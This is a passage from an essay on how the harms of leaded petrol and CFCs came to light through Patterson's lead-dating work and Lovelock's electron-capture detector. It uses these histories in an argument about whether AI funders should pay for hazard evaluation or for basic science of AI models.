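# Environmental harms found by scientists studying something else, and what they imply for funding AI research

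## Two products that passed their safety tests

American companies introduced tetraethyl lead and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s and early 1930s. Refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Manufacturers used CFCs, which are unreactive gases of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, in refrigerators and later in spray cans. Thomas Midgley, an American mechanical engineer who learned chemistry on the job, led the work on both. Both products passed early examinations by government scientists.

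Leaded gasoline and CFCs both did damage that their safety tests did not cover. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who according to Caltech had set out to measure the age of the Earth, found that lead from exhaust pipes had spread through the air, the sea and human bodies. CFCs, which the British inventor James Lovelock measured in clean air with a new detector, turned out to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

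These two histories may bear on a choice facing people who fund artificial intelligence (AI) research. They can pay for tests that look for dangers somebody has already named, or for general study of how AI models work, which may turn up others.

### Tetraethyl lead

Knock is a hammering noise in a petrol engine, and by the First World War it was limiting the power designers could get from aircraft engines. Charles Kettering ran the laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where Midgley went to work in 1916. Kettering recalled in his *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr* that Midgley used instruments to trace the noise to an abrupt rise in pressure after the spark had lit the fuel. The two men guessed that red fuel would absorb more heat and burn more smoothly. Midgley had no red dye, so he used iodine, and the knock stopped. Red dyes had no effect, so the iodine must have worked through some property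 other than its colour.

He then tried compounds of nitrogen, phosphorus, arsenic, antimony, selenium and tellurium, all of which had some practical drawback, before reaching tetraethyl lead. Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* describes gains in both engine power and efficiency. After further work, the team kept lead oxide from building up on the valves by adding bromine.

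Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. In October 1924 five men died at a refinery in New Jersey after intense exposure to the concentrated additive; Kovarik writes that the poisoned workers suddenly went insane. Others died at plants in New Jersey and Ohio. The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925, after distributing about 300 million gallons. Later that month the Surgeon General, the head of the U.S. Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington. The conference asked him to appoint a committee of seven medical and scientific authorities and resolved that only public money should pay for the investigation.

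Everyone involved accepted that the concentrated liquid could kill the people who made and mixed it. The committee had about seven months to find out whether the diluted product endangered drivers, garage workers and the public. J. P. Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, therefore looked for people who had long been using the fuel and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati.

The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes how Leake's team examined 252 men. Seventy-seven of them drove cars on leaded petrol, and 36 drove on ordinary petrol. Another 57 handled leaded petrol in garages, filling stations and delivery trucks, and 21 did similar work with ordinary petrol. The last 61 worked in two factories with a serious lead dust problem, and Leake included them to check that his methods could detect lead poisoning. Each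 man received a random number so that the doctors and laboratory staff did not know his group. They measured the lead in his faeces, counted the red blood cells with the specks ("stippling") that lead can produce, and tested the strength of his forearm muscles.

By the standards of its time this was a careful study, and its results reassured the committee:

- The two groups of drivers were practically identical, both in the lead they excreted and in their blood cells.
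- Garage workers who handled leaded petrol showed somewhat more lead than those who did not. About 15 per cent of them excreted 0.3 milligrams or more per gram of ash, against over 80 per cent of the factory workers.
- No driver or garage worker had clear symptoms of lead poisoning.

The committee's members, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), concluded in the same bulletin that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, as long as proper rules governed its sale. The rules that the Public Health Service then proposed dealt with the dangers of handling the additive and the fuel. Factories were to examine their workers' blood, only large distribution centres were to mix the additive into petrol, and filling stations were to warn customers not to clean things with the fuel.

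The study could not measure slow exposure across a whole population. It included no women or children. Its median subject had been exposed for about two years, and the committee wrote that its negative result held only for a period of that length. Both groups of drivers worked in Dayton, so any lead that exhaust had added to the city's air generally would have reached both, and comparing them could not have revealed it.

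The committee knew much of this. Howell and colleagues warned that wider use might create very different conditions from those they had studied, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body causes poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. They urged Congress to fund continued investigation. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, nobody acted on the recommendation.

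Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had raised the same worry at the conference of May 1925. He said that lead was a cumulative poison and that nobody knew how many tens of thousands of Americans already carried it in their bodies. A house painter, he said, might be just able to excrete lead as fast as he took it in, so a little more from the street could make it build up. According to the conference proceedings, Henderson also complained that the Surgeon General could neither forbid the fuel nor spend money on investigating it without a special act of Congress, whereas a food would have come under full legal control.

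### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide, chloromethane and propane. These were poisonous, flammable or both, and a leak could injure or kill, as Jacobsen notes in *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*, a teaching text for the American Chemical Society. Midgley looked for a replacement that was neither flammable nor poisonous. He used the periodic table to identify fluorine as a candidate, despite warnings that it was dangerous. He and his assistants then made dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl2F2), now known as CFC-12 and long sold as Freon.

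They tested it on animals at once, and the outcome depended partly on luck. Midgley could make only three or four batches from the raw material available, and an impurity made all but one of them deadly, but the clean batch happened to come first. Kettering wrote that in the last stage of the test, the experimenters replaced all the nitrogen in the animals' air, nearly four-fifths of it, with CFC-12, and the animals were still unhurt. When Midgley presented the gas to other chemists in 1930, he filled his lungs with it and breathed out over a candle, putting out the flame.

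The U.S. Bureau of Mines then tested the gas at Midgley's suggestion, with the cooperation of Frigidaire, the refrigerator company he was working for. One of the investigators was R. R. Sayers, who had reported the Bureau's animal experiments on leaded petrol in 1925. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) knew, as they wrote in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, that a large part of the public might come into contact with the new gas. They were thinking of people breathing it near a refrigerator or in an air-conditioned building, and they focused mainly on health and explosion hazards in those settings. The makers chose the compound for sale based on these results and those of another laboratory.

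Underwriters' Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, built a grading scheme out of similar experiments over the following decade. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*, a later review in the *Journal of the Society of Cosmetic Chemists*, describes the procedure. The testers put twelve guinea pigs in a chamber with a fixed concentration of gas. They removed three survivors after five minutes, three more after half an hour, and the rest after one or two hours, then watched them or examined their organs over the next two to ten days. Sulphur dioxide was in class 1, the most toxic, because a concentration of 0.5 to 1 per cent killed or seriously injured the animals within five minutes. Ammonia was in class 2. CFC-12 was in class 6, the safest, because two hours at 20 per cent did not injure the animals. The related compound CFC-11 (CCl3F) was rated slightly less safe.

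The design suited its purpose of protecting a householder, repairman or firefighter from a sudden leak. Regulators and hygienists had little reason to doubt the result. In 1945, one of them proposed the first workplace limit for CFC-12, which was 100,000 parts per million, or a tenth of the air in the room. Hygienists later cut the limit to 1,000 parts per million as a matter of good housekeeping, since they thought no contaminant should exceed that level.

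General Motors and Du Pont formed a company to make the gas, and production began in December 1930, according to Salem Press. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *CFCs Are Invented* puts output of CFC-12 at 545 tons in 1931 and 20,000 tons a year by 1945. By the early 1970s, Jacobsen reports, the world was making nearly a million tons of CFCs a year. Most of this went into products designed to release the gas. In his preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001), Karim Ahmed wrote that over two-thirds of CFCs went into aerosol cans in the 1960s and 1970s.

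Exposing a guinea pig to a gas in a chamber can show whether the gas is poisonous to breathe, but none of these tests examined where the gas would go over the following decades or what sunlight would do to it at high altitude. This mattered because the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light, is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up. CFC-12 was safe in a kitchen because almost nothing there reacts with it, and for the same reason it could last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

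### What it means to find a harm

The damage in both cases was an unmeasured harm, meaning damage that no safety test or routine measurement in use at the time was designed to detect. A harm can be unmeasured even if someone feared it. In 1925, Henderson feared that lead would slowly build up in the population, but no test then in use could have shown it.

The guinea pig experiments and Leake's examination of the 252 men were aimed research, meaning they were set up to find or measure a harm named in advance. Research is unaimed when the researcher does not think the question is about harm, as in dating a meteorite. The label depends on the question, not the person, so a scientist can switch from unaimed to aimed research when he starts to worry about what he has found.

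"Finding" a harm can mean detecting it (measuring something unexpected), recognising it (seeing that it may do harm) or proving it (showing that it does). Suppose a family's water bill is a third higher than usual for three months running, and they pay it without looking into why. The meter has detected a leak under the kitchen floor, but nobody has recognised it. Recognition comes when someone wonders where the water is going, and proof comes when a plumber lifts the boards and finds the joists rotting. Years can pass between these steps, and different people may take them.

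The 1926 bulletin may contain a real case of detection without recognition. For comparison, the chemists analysed 20 faecal samples from ten workers at the Public Health Service's laboratory in Washington who had no known exposure to lead. Every sample contained some lead, from 0.047 to 0.290 milligrams per gram of ash. The Public Health Service committee inferred that "normal" faeces may contain lead from accidental exposures, and used the figure as a baseline. In its conclusions, the committee did not discuss whether the baseline was itself a sign of harm.

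The distinction between aimed and unaimed work also applies to AI. An AI model is a program whose makers train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand, so they do not know in advance everything it will do. Hazard evaluation is aimed research that tests a model for a named danger, such as help with weapons, hacking or deception. An evaluator might place the model in a sealed-off computer network with known security holes, tell it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. Basic science of AI models is unaimed research into how models learn, represent what they have learned and generalise to new cases, with no particular danger in mind. A researcher might train a small model to do clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two, and then work out from the numbers inside it what method it has learned.

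### The argument for AI funders

Someone who wants to draw a lesson for AI from lead and CFCs needs five premises.

1. Those who first found these harms were not looking for harm. This is a claim about what particular scientists thought they were doing, and its truth may depend on whether "found" means detection, recognition or proof.
2. Research aimed at harm was not finding them. Public health researchers and industrial toxicologists were at work throughout the period, and the premise holds that their methods were missing the damage.
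3. The pattern is general. Lead and CFCs must be typical of how unmeasured harms come to light, and not two famous stories that survive because they turned out well. The distortion that arises when people remember and count only the successes is a selection effect.
4. AI models resemble these cases in the respects that matter. The likeness has to lie in whatever made unaimed research fruitful for lead and CFCs, and wide use of a new product may not be enough.
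5. The next unit of money would find more through basic science than through hazard evaluation. The comparison is between what an extra million dollars would buy in each field now, given what funders already spend there, and not between their past records.

Therefore funders should shift money from hazard evaluation towards basic science of AI models.

A more modest conclusion is that funders should support basic science as well as hazard evaluation. Basic science would then have to find enough to justify its cost compared with other uses of the money, but it would not have to outperform hazard evaluation at the margin.

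## Lead in the dating laboratory

The premise that nobody was looking for harm depends heavily on the case of Clair Patterson, a chemist who learned to use a mass spectrometer, a machine that sorts atoms by weight, while working on the atomic bomb project during the war. In 1948, as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, he began measuring tiny amounts of lead to date rocks and meteorites. In 1965 he warned that the average American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

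### Dating a rock by its lead

Atoms of the same element can differ in weight, and these versions are called isotopes. Lead has four common isotopes, and radioactive decay adds to three of them. Uranium-238 decays very slowly into lead-206, uranium-235 decays faster into lead-207, and thorium decays into lead-208. Decay doesn't add to the fourth, lead-204, so its amount stays fixed and geologists can compare the others with it.

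If a crystal takes in uranium but no lead when it forms, then after T years the ratio of lead-206 atoms to remaining uranium-238 atoms is e^(λT) − 1. The decay constant λ is roughly the fraction of the uranium that decays each year, about 1.5 parts in ten billion for uranium-238. A chemist who measures this ratio can solve for T.

Zircon, a mineral that occurs in granite as crystals no bigger than a pinhead, comes close to this ideal. Clair Patterson said in an interview for Caltech's archives (*Clair C. Patterson*, 1995) that geologists had dated only six or seven rocks this way before the late 1940s, all from uranium ores that yielded milligrams of lead. Zircons yielded micrograms, a thousand times less. Patterson's adviser, Harrison Brown, assigned the uranium measurements to another student, George Tilton, and the lead measurements to Patterson. Once the method worked, Patterson was to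 try it on a meteorite and calculate the age of the Earth, which Brown told him would be easy.

### An answer known in advance

Brown obtained a piece of granite that had formed at the same time as a uranium ore known to be about a billion years old. Tilton measured the uranium in the granite's zircons. From the age and the amount of uranium, he and his fellow student Patterson could calculate how much lead the zircons should contain and in what mix of isotopes, but Patterson kept finding too much lead when he measured it.

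In an invented example, a sample of zircons is a billion years old and contains 7 micrograms of uranium-238, so it should also contain 1 microgram of lead-206. While the chemist dissolves and purifies the zircons, dust, glassware and acids add 2 micrograms of stray lead. He measures 3 micrograms and, if he assumes it all came from decay, calculates an age of 2.6 billion years. The same contamination would have added only 0.2 per cent to a milligram of lead from an ore, too little for him to notice.

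An age of 2.6 billion years would also have looked plausible, because geologists at the time commonly put the age of the Earth at 3.3 billion. A chemist working on a granite of unknown age could have published the result in good faith. Patterson knew his result was wrong only because he already knew the right answer from Tilton's uranium measurements and the age of the ore.

Patterson then had to find out where the lead was coming from. To learn how much a particular acid or beaker contributed, he had to analyse it, and the analysis added more stray lead. He used simultaneous equations to separate the two, which by his account took years. Everything he used contained industrial lead. He eventually found that people shed it from their hair and clothes, and that one person walking in could contaminate a whole clean laboratory.

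In *Clair Cameron Patterson*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Tilton (1998) remembers the first laboratory he shared with Patterson as very dusty, in one of the oldest buildings on the campus. Even so, Patterson reduced his blank there, the lead found when the whole procedure is run without a sample, to about 0.1 micrograms. Caltech's retrospective dates the discovery of the contamination to the mid-1950s, after Patterson had announced the age of the Earth. Patterson himself placed it during his zircon work, which ended with his doctorate in 1951. His date seems more likely, since he could hardly have got his blanks so low without knowing that stray lead was a problem.

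Most people who measured lead in food, water or blood had no independent measurement to check their results against. The Public Health Service's chemists had none in 1926, when they used the lead levels of their unexposed colleagues as a baseline.

Stray lead in a laboratory also tends to hide pollution, because it adds proportionally most to the cleanest samples. Tilton describes a case from 1980. Government fisheries laboratories had reported 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh tuna and 700 in canned tuna, so canning appeared to less than double the lead. Patterson and his colleague Dorothy Settle found 0.3 in the fresh fish and 1,400 in the canned, more than four thousand times as much. When the fisheries laboratory analysed fresh tuna that Caltech had prepared, it still measured 20 nanograms per gram.

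### The age of the Earth

The Earth's lead is a mixture of the lead it started with and the lead that uranium and thorium have since added by decaying. Calculating the Earth's age required knowing the mix of isotopes in the original lead. Brown proposed measuring it in iron meteorites. He reasoned that they had formed with the rest of the solar system but contained almost no uranium, so their lead should have stayed the same.

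Patterson confirmed this for a meteorite from Canyon Diablo in Arizona. In its troilite, an iron sulphide, he and his colleagues found 0.025 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of lead-204. Over the life of the solar system, that much uranium would raise the ratio of lead-206 to lead-204, which was 9.46, by about 0.025. The change was too small for him to measure.

Accounts date the discovery to 1953, 1955 or 1956, and each of those years did include a relevant event. In 1953 Patterson, by then at Caltech, separated the lead from the Canyon Diablo troilite and took it back to Chicago, where the physicist Mark Inghram had a new mass spectrometer. The measurements gave an age of about 4.5 billion years. Patterson reported the result that year in a National Academy of Sciences conference volume, and *Getting Older* (1954), in Physics Today, brought it to a wider audience.

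The 1953 figure assumed that the Earth and the meteorites had started with the same lead. Patterson could not yet defend that assumption, as he later admitted in *Age of meteorites and the earth* (1956). He needed lead from stony meteorites, which do contain uranium, to show that meteorites as a group behaved as the theory required. He presented the fuller case at a conference in Pennsylvania in September 1955 and published it in 1956.

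The method in the 1956 paper does not require anyone to measure uranium. Let R₁ be the ratio of lead-207 to lead-204 in a meteorite today, and R₂ the ratio of lead-206 to lead-204. Each equals its starting value plus whatever decay has added:

R₁ = (starting value) + (U/k)(e^(λ₁T) − 1)

R₂ = (starting value) + U(e^(λ₂T) − 1)

- U is the number of uranium-238 atoms per atom of lead-204 in that meteorite today.
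- k is the number of uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 today, 137.8, which Patterson took to be the same everywhere.
- λ₁ is the decay constant of uranium-235, 9.72 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.
- λ₂ is the decay constant of uranium-238, 1.537 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.
- T is the age.

Now take two meteorites, a and b, and subtract one from the other. If they started with the same lead, the starting values cancel. Dividing the first difference by the second also removes the uranium:

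(R₁ₐ − R₁ᵦ) / (R₂ₐ − R₂ᵦ) = (e^(λ₁T) − 1) / (k(e^(λ₂T) − 1))

The left side contains only lead ratios, which a mass spectrometer can measure, and the only unknown on the right is T. If several meteorites have the same age and the same starting lead, their ratios lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, and the slope of the line gives the age. Patterson had five:

| Meteorite | Type | Lead-206 / lead-204 | Lead-207 / lead-204 |
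|---|---|---|---|
| Nuevo Laredo, Mexico | stone | 50.28 | 34.86 |
| Forest City, Iowa | stone | 19.27 | 15.95 |
| Modoc, Kansas | stone | 19.48 | 15.76 |
| Henbury, Australia | iron | 9.55 | 10.38 |
| Canyon Diablo, Arizona | iron | 9.46 | 10.34 |

For the first and last rows, the left side of the equation is 24.52 divided by 40.82, or 0.601, which gives an age of about 4.58 billion years. Patterson's line through all five rows gave 4.55 billion years, plus or minus 70 million.

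Contamination could have spoiled this result too. The lead in the Forest City and Modoc meteorites was close to ordinary modern lead from the Earth, so a sceptic could say that Patterson had measured contamination. Tilton explains that the Nuevo Laredo stone removed this objection, because its lead fitted the same age but was unlike any ever found in a rock from the Earth.

Patterson also had to show that the Earth belonged with the meteorites. For a sample of average Earth lead, he chose recent mud from the ocean floor, since one sample contains material from a wide area of land. Its ratios were 19.0 and 15.5. The meteorite line predicts about 16.0 for the second ratio, and he considered the match close enough. His estimate of the Earth's age has lasted, although *The Age of the Earth*, a later paper in the same journal, makes the Earth about 0.1 billion years younger than primitive meteorites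 and treats its age as the time since it finished growing.

### Too much lead in the sea

Patterson's work on ocean sediment led him to lead pollution. He had lost interest in the planet's age and wanted to use lead isotopes to trace how the continents had formed and moved. Rivers carry eroded rock to the sea, so layers of sediment record what was eroding and when. He and Tsaihwa Chow, a geochemist, measured lead in sediments from the Atlantic and the Pacific and published the results in 1962.

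To use the sediment in this way, they had to separate two kinds of lead. *Lead Isotopes and Uranium Contents in Experimental Mohole Cores (Guadalupe Site)*, by Chow, Tatsumoto and Patterson, distinguishes the lead in clay minerals from the lead in organic debris and in minerals that form on the sea floor. The lead in the clay arrived as solid grains. The rest had been dissolved in seawater, and weak acid could wash it out without disturbing the clay. Other scientists had already worked out how fast the sediment built up, so Patterson could calculate how much dissolved lead had passed through the ocean each year in prehistoric times.

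He compared this with the lead now entering the sea. In his 1995 interview he recalled multiplying other chemists' measurements of lead in rivers by the flow of all the world's rivers, which gave a figure about a hundred times the prehistoric one. He did not trust those measurements, because the chemists had not learned to control contamination. Either the measurements were wrong or far more lead was reaching the sea than in the past.

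Tilton describes the comparison in the 1962 paper differently, saying Chow and Patterson calculated that people were releasing about eighty times as much lead into the environment each year as was settling into ocean sediments. This version does not depend on the river measurements, but lead released on land may stay there. Chow and Patterson called their calculations provisional, but Tilton dates Patterson's concern about pollution to this paper, about a decade after Patterson first detected lead all over his laboratory.

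Patterson and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto, of the U.S. Geological Survey, then measured the seawater itself. In 1963 they reported that deep water contained between a third and a tenth as much lead as surface water, the opposite of the pattern for most elements. Surface water mixes very slowly with the water below, so the extra lead near the top had probably arrived recently. Patterson estimated how much extra lead there would be if the upper layer of all the oceans resembled the places he had sampled. Cars had burned more than enough leaded petrol to account for that amount.

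Ships shed lead into the water around them, which could also have produced this pattern, so Patterson later built special samplers to avoid this contamination. Schaule and Patterson (1981), in *Lead concentrations in the northeast Pacific*, again found more lead at the surface than in the deep. They estimated that the air was delivering about ten times as much lead to the open North Pacific as the sediments had received in prehistoric times. This is well below a hundredfold, but the estimate covers only the lead that falls on a remote part of the ocean, not all the lead that industry releases worldwide.

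### Snow, city air and petrol

If the lead in the surface water came from car exhausts, it must have travelled through the air. In the winter of 1962–63, Patterson and Tatsumoto collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen, an isolated peak in northern California. The snow contained 10 to 100 times as much lead as the seawater. They published snow and seawater measurements together in Tatsumoto and Patterson (1963), *Concentrations of common lead in some Atlantic and Mediterranean waters*.

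Isotopes suggested where the lead had come from. Ores differ in age and in the amount of uranium that once surrounded them, so lead from different mines has different proportions of the four isotopes. The lead in the Mount Lassen snow matched lead from the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles to the south, and from petrol that Chow had collected in San Diego. It did not match the lead in prehistoric sediment off the California coast.

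The mismatch with the old sediment is good evidence that the lead in the snow did not occur naturally in the region. The match with petrol is slightly weaker evidence that petrol was the source, because paint or solder made from the same ores would have the same mix of isotopes. The quantities also point to petrol. Caltech's *Lead*, a research note from October 1965, reports that leaded petrol put about a hundred times as much absorbable lead into the air as coal ash and paint dust did.

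### A hundred times the natural level

Patterson published his estimate of lead in the human body in the *Archives of Environmental Health* in September 1965. The accepted view was that industry had no more than about doubled people's natural exposure. He argued that this view was based on faulty measurements, because laboratories had contaminated the prehistoric samples they analysed, making them seem to contain almost as much lead as modern ones.

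He had no uncontaminated person to measure, so he estimated the natural level of lead from other metals. The clearest comparison, in his 1995 account, was with barium. Plants, animals and people all need calcium, and they take in some barium with it because the two metals are chemically similar. But barium is poisonous, and living things have evolved to exclude most of it, so the amount of barium relative to calcium falls at every step from rock to soil to plant to person.

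Scientists studying fallout from nuclear tests had already measured barium in food and in people. Their figures showed that the ratio of barium to calcium was about a hundred times lower in people than in rock. The ratio of lead to calcium, however, was about the same in both. If the body excludes lead roughly as well as it excludes barium, then people had about a hundred times too much lead.

The weak point is the "if". Lead is not barium, and nobody had shown that the body treats them alike. The note from Caltech lists several other metals that Patterson compared, including strontium, mercury and tin, which made the argument less dependent on one of them. It also gives his estimates of how much lead a person absorbed each day:

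| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical in 1965 (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in a city, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco, a pack and a half a day | none | 10 |

A non-smoker in a city therefore absorbed about thirty times the natural amount of lead. Average blood contained 0.25 parts per million. At two to three times that level, 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million, people became visibly ill and doctors recognised lead poisoning.

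Years later, Patterson tested his estimate of a hundredfold increase in lead on the bones of Peruvians who had died about 1,600 years earlier. The estimate was too low, because modern skeletons had 700 to 1,200 times as much lead as the Peruvian ones, but the same amount of barium.

Patterson had shown that the normal level of lead was higher than the natural level, and he thought it was probably doing damage. His work didn't prove that ordinary exposure was making people ill, but later health studies did.

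### The record in the ice

Snow in Greenland and Antarctica does not melt, so each year's snowfall buries the last and keeps a sample of the air. Patterson went to both places to see when lead levels had started to rise. The old snow contained about a thousandth as much lead as the purified water in most laboratories. So his team dug shafts and tunnels and worked in acid-washed plastic suits and gloves. They sawed out large blocks, shaved off the outer layers, and melted what remained in containers they had cleaned in California and flown north in sealed plastic.

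The results appeared in Murozumi, Chow and Patterson (1969), *Chemical Concentrations of Pollutant Lead Aerosols, Terrestrial Dusts, and Sea Salts*. According to Tilton, modern Greenland snow contained over a hundred times as much lead as snow from before the industrial revolution, and most of the rise had come in the previous hundred years. In 1995 Patterson remembered the increase as two or three hundred times. Petrol cannot explain the early part of the rise, since refiners did not add lead until 1923. Patterson attributed the lead in the atmosphere to smelters as well as cars.

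The first estimate of the increase in lead in Antarctica was about a tenth of the one for Greenland, and later work with cleaner blanks reduced it to a factor of two. Even Patterson's laboratory had been contaminating its cleanest samples with lead. The Greenland increase was much larger, and later measurements also supported it. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol around 1973, and by 1991 scientists had reported that Greenland snow contained 7.5 times less lead than it had twenty years earlier.

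For a long time hardly anyone could check the polar measurements. Patterson thought other laboratories only began to make them successfully in about 1980, mostly after sending people to California to learn from him.

### Who paid

The Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency in charge of nuclear weapons and power, paid for Patterson's and Tilton's doctoral work. When Patterson applied for money to measure the age of the Earth, the Commission turned him down because, he said, it was not interested in the question. Brown rewrote the proposal in his own name, explaining how the work would be useful, and the Commission approved it.

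Brown kept doing this at Caltech. He told the Commission that ordinary granite contained enough uranium to be worth extracting for power. Patterson remembered him saying that one ton of granite was worth 10,000 tons of coal. That cannot be right, because a ton of granite contains a few grams of uranium, and a gram yields about as much energy as three tons of coal. It seems more likely that Patterson misremembered the number than that Brown exaggerated so wildly, so Patterson's other recollections from 1995 need the same caution.

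After four or five years, Brown turned to the oil industry for money. He argued that lead isotopes could help to identify layers of sediment, and so might help companies find oil. A group of oil companies gave large sums every year to run Patterson's laboratory, for work that Patterson said had nothing to do with oil. Patterson then concluded that the lead in the sea came from petrol. He recalled that the companies cut off his money and tried to persuade the Atomic Energy Commission to do the same.

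Evidence from the time supports part of this story. Caltech's note of October 1965 names two sponsors of the lead research, the Public Health Service and the Atomic Energy Commission. If the oil companies did lobby the Commission, they had not succeeded by then. The 1969 report on the polar snow carries a contract number in the Commission's style, which suggests that the Commission was still paying. The 1965 note does not mention oil companies, which is consistent with their having already withdrawn or never having paid. Tilton's memoir does not mention their money either. The evidence for the grants and their withdrawal is therefore mainly Patterson's account, given thirty years later.

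Patterson's question had no practical aim, but most of his early funders wanted practical results. The Commission wanted to know about uranium and, according to Patterson, the oil companies wanted to find oil. He got money for dating the Earth and tracing the continents because Brown could describe the work as something else. By 1965 a health agency was also paying, so at least some of the money for the last stage of the research came from people whose job was to prevent harm.

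### What Patterson thought he was doing

In 1995 an interviewer asked Patterson whether he had been thinking about the environment when he went to the poles and the volcanoes. "No, I was not! Science, science, science!" he answered. He had wanted to know the natural level of lead, and he measured the pollution only because it interfered with that measurement. Environmentalists then used his results.

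A letter he wrote in February 1965 partly supports him. He was sending the revised manuscript of his warning to the editor of the *Archives of Environmental Health*, and he told her that the work was not basic research, was outside his interests, and had taken most of a year, which he had spent on it "with reluctance and to the detriment of research in geochemistry". Toxicologists and public health officials had already insulted him over it, and he looked forward to being finished. After it appeared, Robert Kehoe, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, called him more of a zealot than a scientist.

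The letter also shows that by 1964 he knew he was doing aimed research. He had spent months working out how much lead people carried and whether it was dangerous, and in the 1965 paper he called for removing lead from petrol, food cans, paint and water pipes. The denial therefore fits his work on zircons, meteorites and sediments much better than it fits that paper.

In October 1965 Patterson wrote to the governor of California and to Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution. In June 1966 he told Muskie's subcommittee that officials were confusing the normal level of lead in people with the natural level. He was still arguing the point in 1980, in a 78-page dissent from a National Research Council report that he considered too timid.

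## CFCs in clean air: a detection without recognition

Clair Patterson detected stray lead by accident and worked out what it meant over more than a decade. James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, set out to measure CFCs in clean air, but in 1973 he wrote in *Nature* that they were harmless, leaving others to recognise the danger.

### How the detector works

Lovelock's instrument fits on the end of a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates a mixture by carrying it through a long tube in a stream of unreactive gas. Different compounds travel at different speeds, so they leave the tube one at a time, and a detector registers each one.

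*The Saga of the Electron-Capture Detector* (Ettre and Morris, 2007) describes the detector in detail. The detector is a small chamber containing two electrodes and a piece of radioactive foil. Radiation from the foil knocks electrons off molecules of the carrier gas, usually nitrogen. Nitrogen does not capture free electrons, so a few volts across the chamber draw them to the positive electrode in a small, steady current. When a compound containing chlorine or fluorine arrives, its molecules capture some of the electrons. A molecule with an extra electron moves much more slowly than a free electron, so it will probably meet a positive ion and neutralize it before reaching the electrode. The current therefore falls, and the size of the fall shows how much of the compound is there.

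The detector can find tiny traces because so few other substances disturb the current. In his Blue Planet Prize lecture of 1997, Lovelock said that it gives no response to over 99.9 per cent of organic compounds. At 50 parts per trillion, a millilitre of air contains about a billion molecules of CFC-11, which weigh roughly 0.3 picograms (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). In 1962 an American manufacturer advertised its version of the detector with a picture of the signal from one picogram of pesticide. If CFC-11 gives a similar signal, a few millilitres of air would have contained enough to detect. In *How I invented the electron capture detector*, an interview from 2001, Lovelock claimed a far lower limit of 100,000 molecules.

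### What he built it for

Lovelock came across the effect twice before he understood it. In the late 1940s he worked for Britain's Medical Research Council, which wanted to know whether cold draughts cause colds. Existing instruments could not measure such faint air movements, so he made one that used radium scraped from the dials of a wartime aircraft. Cigarette smoke and traces of halocarbons, the family of compounds that includes CFCs, disturbed it, but according to Ettre and Morris, nobody was interested.

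By the mid-1950s he was at the Council's National Institute for Medical Research, freezing hamsters and reviving them. He wanted to know how freezing damages cells, which meant analysing the fatty acids in their membranes. Archer Martin and Tony James, who had invented gas chromatography, worked one floor above him. Their method needed milligrams of material and he had only micrograms, so one of them suggested he invent a more sensitive detector.

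He tried a radioactive source with nitrogen and a low voltage, and got large peaks from samples he believed were pure. He did not yet know that the peaks came from traces of electron-capturing impurities. Then he injected a sample dissolved in carbon tetrachloride, a common solvent, and the current dropped to zero and stayed there for weeks. He put the device aside. Soon afterwards the institute ran out of nitrogen, so he used argon instead. This produced a different detector, which solved the fatty acid problem.

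Lovelock went back to the electron-capturing effect out of curiosity. He asked the institute's director, Sir Charles Harington, for permission to spend time on it and warned that it might have no practical use. Harington answered that as long as the science was good he was "not much concerned about its immediate medical value". Lovelock finished the detector at Yale in 1958 and 1959 with S. R. Lipsky, a medical professor who was studying fatty acids and heart disease.

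This part of the story is good evidence for research without a set goal. A medical agency paid for the early work, and its director let a scientist follow an oddity that had nothing to do with his job. But the detector was also unusually likely to find pollutants, whoever used it. The Marine Biological Association (2023) notes that the few compounds the detector responds to have repeatedly turned out to matter as pesticides, explosives, poisons and pollutants. Someone who tests air with it is more likely to find something harmful than someone whose instrument responds to everything.

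### Haze over Ireland

Lovelock left the institute in 1961 and later worked from home as an independent scientist. In *Measuring the atmosphere*, another interview from 2001, he recalls that the summer air around his Wiltshire village turned hazy whenever the wind blew from Europe. It looked and smelt like the smog he knew from Los Angeles. His friends at the Meteorological Office told him it could not be smog and was probably some kind of agricultural haze.

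To settle the question, he looked for something in the haze that could only have come from cities. CFCs were ideal because they have no natural source and people release them mostly where people live. When the next haze arrived, he found three times as much CFC in it as in the clear air before it.

He made the same measurements at his holiday cottage on Bantry Bay, in the far west of Ireland. Hazy air from the east contained 150 parts per trillion of CFC-11, and clear air from the Atlantic contained 50. The haze was therefore man-made. Later investigations showed that it was smog from holiday traffic exhaust that had drifted a thousand miles from France and Italy.

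Accounts disagree about when CFCs were detected in clean air. Ettre and Morris put the first Irish measurements in the summer of 1967, but Lovelock said in his lecture that he bought the cottage in 1968. The American chemist Sherwood Rowland, writing in 1985, dated the discovery of CFC-11 in the atmosphere to 1970, which seems more likely.

The measurements answered his question about haze but raised another. Air that had just crossed the Atlantic should have been clean, yet it contained a steady 50 parts per trillion of the gas. Either the gas was drifting over from America or building up around the world.

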